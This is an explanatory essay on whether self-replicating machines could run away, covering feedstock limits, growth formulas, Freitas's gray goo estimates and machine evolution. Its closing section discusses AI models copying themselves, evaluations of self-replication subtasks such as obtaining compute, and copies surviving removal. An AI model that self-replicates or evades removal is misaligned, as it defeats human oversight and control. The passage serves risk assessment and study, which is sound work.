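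Like the other built-in safeguards, a counter prevents accidents but does not stop a determined builder from omitting it. Cancer shows the risk of relying on a counter alone, since most cancers rebuild their telomeres and their cells keep dividing. Resetting a replicator's counter would take a similar fault or a person with access to its program, so Ellery's limit would be safest in a machine that also cannot evolve.

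## Whether such robots could have run out of control

A limit on copying, such as Ellery's counter, is useful only in a machine that would otherwise keep copying itself. None of the robots built between 2000 and 2008 would have kept copying themselves for long, because they all depended on people for nearly everything. But they depended on people in different ways, some of which engineers could remove much more easily than others.

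### What a runaway needs

A population of machines can run away only if four things are true at once:

1. The machines supply their own parts, energy and instructions.
2. They find their feedstock in the open, without anybody delivering it.
3. They make copies faster than breakdowns, accidents and people remove them.
4. Nobody has a working way to stop them.

Meeting three of the four conditions is not enough. The tropical seaweed that Brown and Duguid described met at least the first three, since it grew from seawater and sunlight in a place where nothing ate it.

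Freitas and Merkle argue that full closure is possible in principle. They cite the factories of the United States, which together can make more factories, as an existing example of closure in parts and energy. For instructions, they cite computer viruses, which carry everything they need to direct their own copying. The factories are weaker evidence than they seem, because people work in them. Freitas and Merkle reasonably count a system as self-replicating even if people run it, but a runaway requires machines that continue without people.

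The 1980 NASA team showed why closure is hard to reach. Engineers list every part of a factory and check whether the factory can make it. They add a machine wherever there is a gap, but that machine's own parts may create new gaps. They also have to check that the factory makes enough of each part fast enough. Microchips are the worst case. By Freitas and Merkle's figures, a chip-making machine that weighs several tons needs about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, and it still has not made a copy of itself.

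Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, has been credited with nearly complete closure in making cars, meaning that Ford supplied almost everything needed to make them. Ore, coal, timber and rubber came from the company's own mines, mills and plantations. The complex covered 1,100 acres but did not build a copy of itself.

The robots in this table were much further from closure. RepRap's 48 per cent excludes nuts, bolts and washers.

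| Condition | GOLEM | Johns Hopkins robot (2003) | Molecubes | RepRap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own parts | No: a bought printer made the bodies, and people added motors and chips | No: four ready-made parts | No: ready-made cubes | 48 per cent by number, but no motors or chips |
| Supplies its own energy | No | No | No: contacts in the table | No |
| Copies its own instructions | Only in simulation | No: people had installed them in the copy | No: every cube already held them | No: people download the files |
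| Finds feedstock in the open | No | No: parts at known spots on a marked surface | No: people filled two feeding points | No: people buy plastic and parts |
| Time to make a copy | Made no copies of itself | 135 seconds | About 2.5 minutes | Depends on the person who assembles it |
| How people can stop it | Stop printing | Stop laying out parts | Stop supplying cubes, or cut the power | Stop assembling printers |

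Energy would have been the easiest problem to solve, since a robot can carry a solar panel or find a socket. Picking parts out of a jumbled heap would have been harder, but engineers could work on it one robot at a time. A robot that did both would still have needed motors and chips made by others. The RepRap project expected later versions of its printer to make their own circuits, but not the chips.

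RepRap is also the only machine in the table that its makers could not have withdrawn, because the designs were free and other people already had them. But each copy needed a person willing to make it. According to The Engineer's *Machine copies itself*, Vik Olliver, a team member in Auckland, printed and assembled the parts for the first copy.

### Growth, and what caps it

If every machine makes one copy of itself in time *T*, and every copy does the same, one machine becomes

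N = 2^(t/T)

machines after time *t*. The numbers stay small for a while and then become enormous, which is why replicators frighten people more than other machines do.

Cornell's demonstration of four-cube robots ended with two robots. If their number had doubled every 2.5 minutes, one robot would have become 1,024 after 25 minutes. These would have contained 4,096 cubes, and people would have had to supply all but the original robot's four. The added cubes would have weighed about 2.6 tonnes, at the 625 grams per cube given in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007). Half of the cubes would have had to arrive in the last two and a half minutes, at nearly 14 a second, each within reach of a robot that was ready for it. The robots would also have needed a powered table with room for a thousand of them.

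A fixed stock of cubes ends the growth abruptly. If the experimenters had left the robots unattended with 400 spare cubes, the robots could have made 100 more. There would have been 64 robots after 15 minutes, and the population would have stopped at 101 during the next round of copying. In general, if each copy uses *v* parts that the machines cannot make, and the stock contains *S* of these parts, the population cannot exceed its starting number plus *S*/*v*. This limit does not depend on the copying time, so faster robots would only reach it sooner.

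Higher closure raises the limit but does not remove it. Freitas and Merkle quote an estimate that 96 per cent closure in a lunar solar-cell factory would cut the material sent from Earth by a factor of 25. Each shipment would support 25 times as much production, but production would still stop when the shipment ran out. Similarly, a thousand sets of motors are enough for only a thousand RepRaps, whether the printer makes 48 per cent of its parts or the 94 per cent that Sells hoped for.

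Robots cannot keep doubling in number if their parts arrive at a fixed rate, even if the supply never runs out. If people deliver enough cubes for one robot a minute, the population grows by one robot a minute, however many robots are waiting. Limited space can also prevent doubling. The Johns Hopkins surface had a single assembly spot, so at 135 seconds a copy it could have produced about 11 robots in 25 minutes, compared with more than 2,000 from unrestricted doubling at the same pace.

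Jones and colleagues estimated that the RepRap population grew from one machine to 4,500 in two and a half years. That is about twelve doublings, or roughly one every two and a half months. This is quick for something people have to build themselves, but the formula fits it only loosely, because companies made some of the machines and because growth of this kind slows when people have as many printers as they want.

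The formula can also include removal, the third condition. If people and breakdowns remove half of the machines in every period *H*, one machine becomes 2^(t/T − t/H) machines on average, and the population grows only if *T* is shorter than *H*. Robots that doubled every month would soon disappear if people dismantled half of them every week. People would have to keep removing the same share of the machines, because removing a fixed number each week fails once the population is large enough. The predator machines that the NASA team proposed had this weakness.

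### Freitas's estimates for microscopic replicators

A fast runaway is much easier to imagine with machines too small to see. In April 2000, the month of Joy's article, Freitas tried to work out how quickly gray goo could consume the living world (*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, 2000).

He imagined a replicator of about 70 million atoms, about as heavy as the smallest living cell, with two arms that each made a million precise movements a second. He estimated that it could copy itself in about 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing else slowed them down, a single replicator and its descendants could convert the living world into replicators and sludge in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

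Freitas estimated that replicators drifting on the wind would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, although an attacker who released them at a million places could cut this to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur could also slow them down. Drexler's diamond-like machines contained far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting to collect enough might make copying up to 41 times slower, unless somebody found a design that used less.

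Waste heat was a more stubborn limit. Turning living matter into machines would release about 100 million joules for every kilogram of machine, and the Earth's surface would warm up until it radiated the heat away. The faster the replicators worked, the hotter it would get, until the heat boiled or burned their feedstock. Freitas calculated that replicators that kept the warming to about 4°C, which he took to be roughly what climatologists would notice at once, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would give themselves away sooner. (By his own figures, 20 months is the time for the last doubling alone, and the whole period in which heat limited the replicators would be about twice as long. This strengthens his case.)

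Replicators that worked slowly might also escape notice, but plants would have time to grow back. Freitas estimated that the replicators would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year to outpace its recovery.

An early warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. In one of Freitas's examples, heat begins to slow the replicators when they have converted only 0.001 per cent of the living world's mass, and they still need about seven months to convert the rest. But by then there are already 50 million tonnes of replicators, and nobody has built the defences needed to destroy them. The estimate also depends heavily on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler thought that a thousandth of this might be enough in theory, in which case the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the feedstock. Freitas replied that nobody knew of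 a design that efficient.

Finney (2000) raised several concerns about Freitas's paper in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a mailing list that May, but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities.

These numbers do not apply to large robots. The 100-second copying time results from the replicators' tiny size. Freitas and Merkle estimated that one of Drexler's microscopic arms could assemble its own weight in about four seconds, compared with 24 days for the chip-making machine. Microscopic replicators could also get both carbon and energy by eating living things. A large robot needs metals and silicon for its motors and chips. Living things contain very little silicon or aluminium, and ordinary rock, which contains plenty of both, supplies almost no energy. Large robots also cannot drift on the wind, and people would see a crowd of them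 long before they detected its heat.

Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle quote, is a better picture of a runaway by large machines. Automatic factories keep working after a war because the survivors have no way to signal to them that it is over, and the factories' search teams strip the country of minerals. This network could meet all four conditions because it is an entire industry with its own supply of ore. It is also hard to overlook, so the survivors know what is happening, but they can no longer shut it down.

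### Whether copying leads to evolution

Freitas thought replicators able to consume the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". But he allowed that they might come from deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps using genetic algorithms, which search by variation and selection as GOLEM did. So it matters whether self-replicating machines would also start to evolve.

Machines must do more than copy themselves to evolve by natural selection. Freitas and Merkle list three requirements: the machines must multiply, offspring must resemble their parents, and some differences must pass from parent to offspring. The Johns Hopkins robots and the molecubes multiplied, but people had installed the program that every copy used, so differences could not build up. GOLEM's designs met all three requirements, but only inside the computer, where Lipson and Pollack had deliberately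 programmed the variation.

Drexler argues that even a machine that passed on its own instructions would probably not evolve. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces his summary. Natural selection works through small, separate changes, and a creature has to function and compete after each one. Living things can usually tolerate such changes, but machines usually cannot because their parts have to fit one another. An engineer avoids this problem by changing many parts at once, so the half-finished design does not have to work.

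Giving a machine wider pipes might improve it, but would also require wider fittings, new valves and different supports. As an illustration, if ten parts have to change together, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing in the right way in any one copy, the chance that all ten do so in the same copy is one in 10³⁰. Drexler concluded, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that building a replicator able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

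The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a reply to Drexler, points out that evolution acts on a machine's instructions and not on its body. If the instructions give the width of the pipes once, and the machine works out the fittings, valves and supports from that, a single change to the width adjusts them all. This is a good objection, and the compact rules that Pollack's group evolved for its modular robots worked in much this way. Whether a replicator can evolve therefore depends on how its designers write the instructions, and it is safer to list each part separately than to have the machine work out some parts from others.

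Errors can also pass from one robot to the next without any change to the instructions. Chris Phoenix suggested that a badly made robot arm might tend to build arms with the same fault, even when following a perfect plan. Encrypting the plan would not prevent this.

Drexler's argument is weakest for machines that a program has evolved. Lipson and Pollack noticed that GOLEM's successful designs still moved well after the lengths of their bars were changed. Yudkowsky's general explanation is that anything produced by a long series of small changes is likely to survive another one. A self-replicating robot with an evolved design would therefore be riskier than one an engineer designed.

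It would still evolve slowly. GOLEM needed about 100,000 tests to produce a crawler. One printer would need about 137 years to make that many robots at 12 hours each, the shortest of GOLEM's three printing times. A growing population could test thousands of designs at the same time, but it would need parts for every robot, so the limit on stock applies here too.

Evolution might not make the robots more independent, either. In the 1960s the American microbiologist Sol Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus, a strand of RNA 4,500 units long, in a test tube and kept it supplied with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. Within 70 generations, strands of only 220 units had taken over. They copied themselves extremely fast but could no longer survive outside the test tube. Freitas and Merkle note that losing something unnecessary is much easier than evolving something new. Selection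 among robots that lived on ready-made cubes would probably favour those that used the cubes fastest, and it would do nothing to help them make their own.

### Whether self-replication is the right thing to measure

The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse. It compares two imaginary nanofactories that can make the same range of products. One turns acetylene into tiny blocks and builds things from them. The other is supplied with finished blocks and only has to assemble them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. An engineer could fairly easily design the block-assembling machine to copy itself, while the acetylene machine would need about 100 times as much machinery to do that. Yet a hostile government that wanted to master the technology would much prefer the acetylene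 machine.

A tower of molecubes could copy itself, but it could do little else with the cubes. Somebody who wanted to do harm would find the commercial printer that made GOLEM's crawlers more useful, even though it could not copy itself, because it could make plastic parts in almost any shape.

Freitas and Merkle offer the best reply to this argument, although they were not addressing it. They hold that nobody can say how well a machine replicates without specifying the materials it uses. The block-assembling machine copies itself from cassettes, so it stops when they run out, whereas a machine that copied itself from soil would not stop. Self-replication is therefore a useful measure of the risk that a machine will replicate out of control, as long as the measure includes the feedstock. A machine that cannot copy itself from anything cannot do this on its own, though several machines might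 do so together, as in Adams and Lipson's example of robots that build one another.

On abuse, the Foresight Institute is right. A factory that can make weapons is dangerous whether or not it can make another factory.

### Software, which needs no parts

A program that copies itself needs no motors or metal. It uses other people's computers, which already have power and a network connection. The number of available computers still limits the number of copies, but a small virus can run on an enormous number of them. A large AI model needs expensive, specialised hardware, so it can run on far fewer computers, and their owners can switch them off if they notice the model.

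The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI models on separate tasks that self-replication would involve, such as obtaining computing power. Passing such a test shows that a model has one of the necessary abilities, but not that copies could survive while people were trying to remove them.

GOLEM relied on random mutations, but AI companies now use their own models to help write the code for the next ones. Drexler's argument concerns random errors, so it doesn't apply to this kind of change. An AI system that helps design its successor can change many things at once, as an engineer does.
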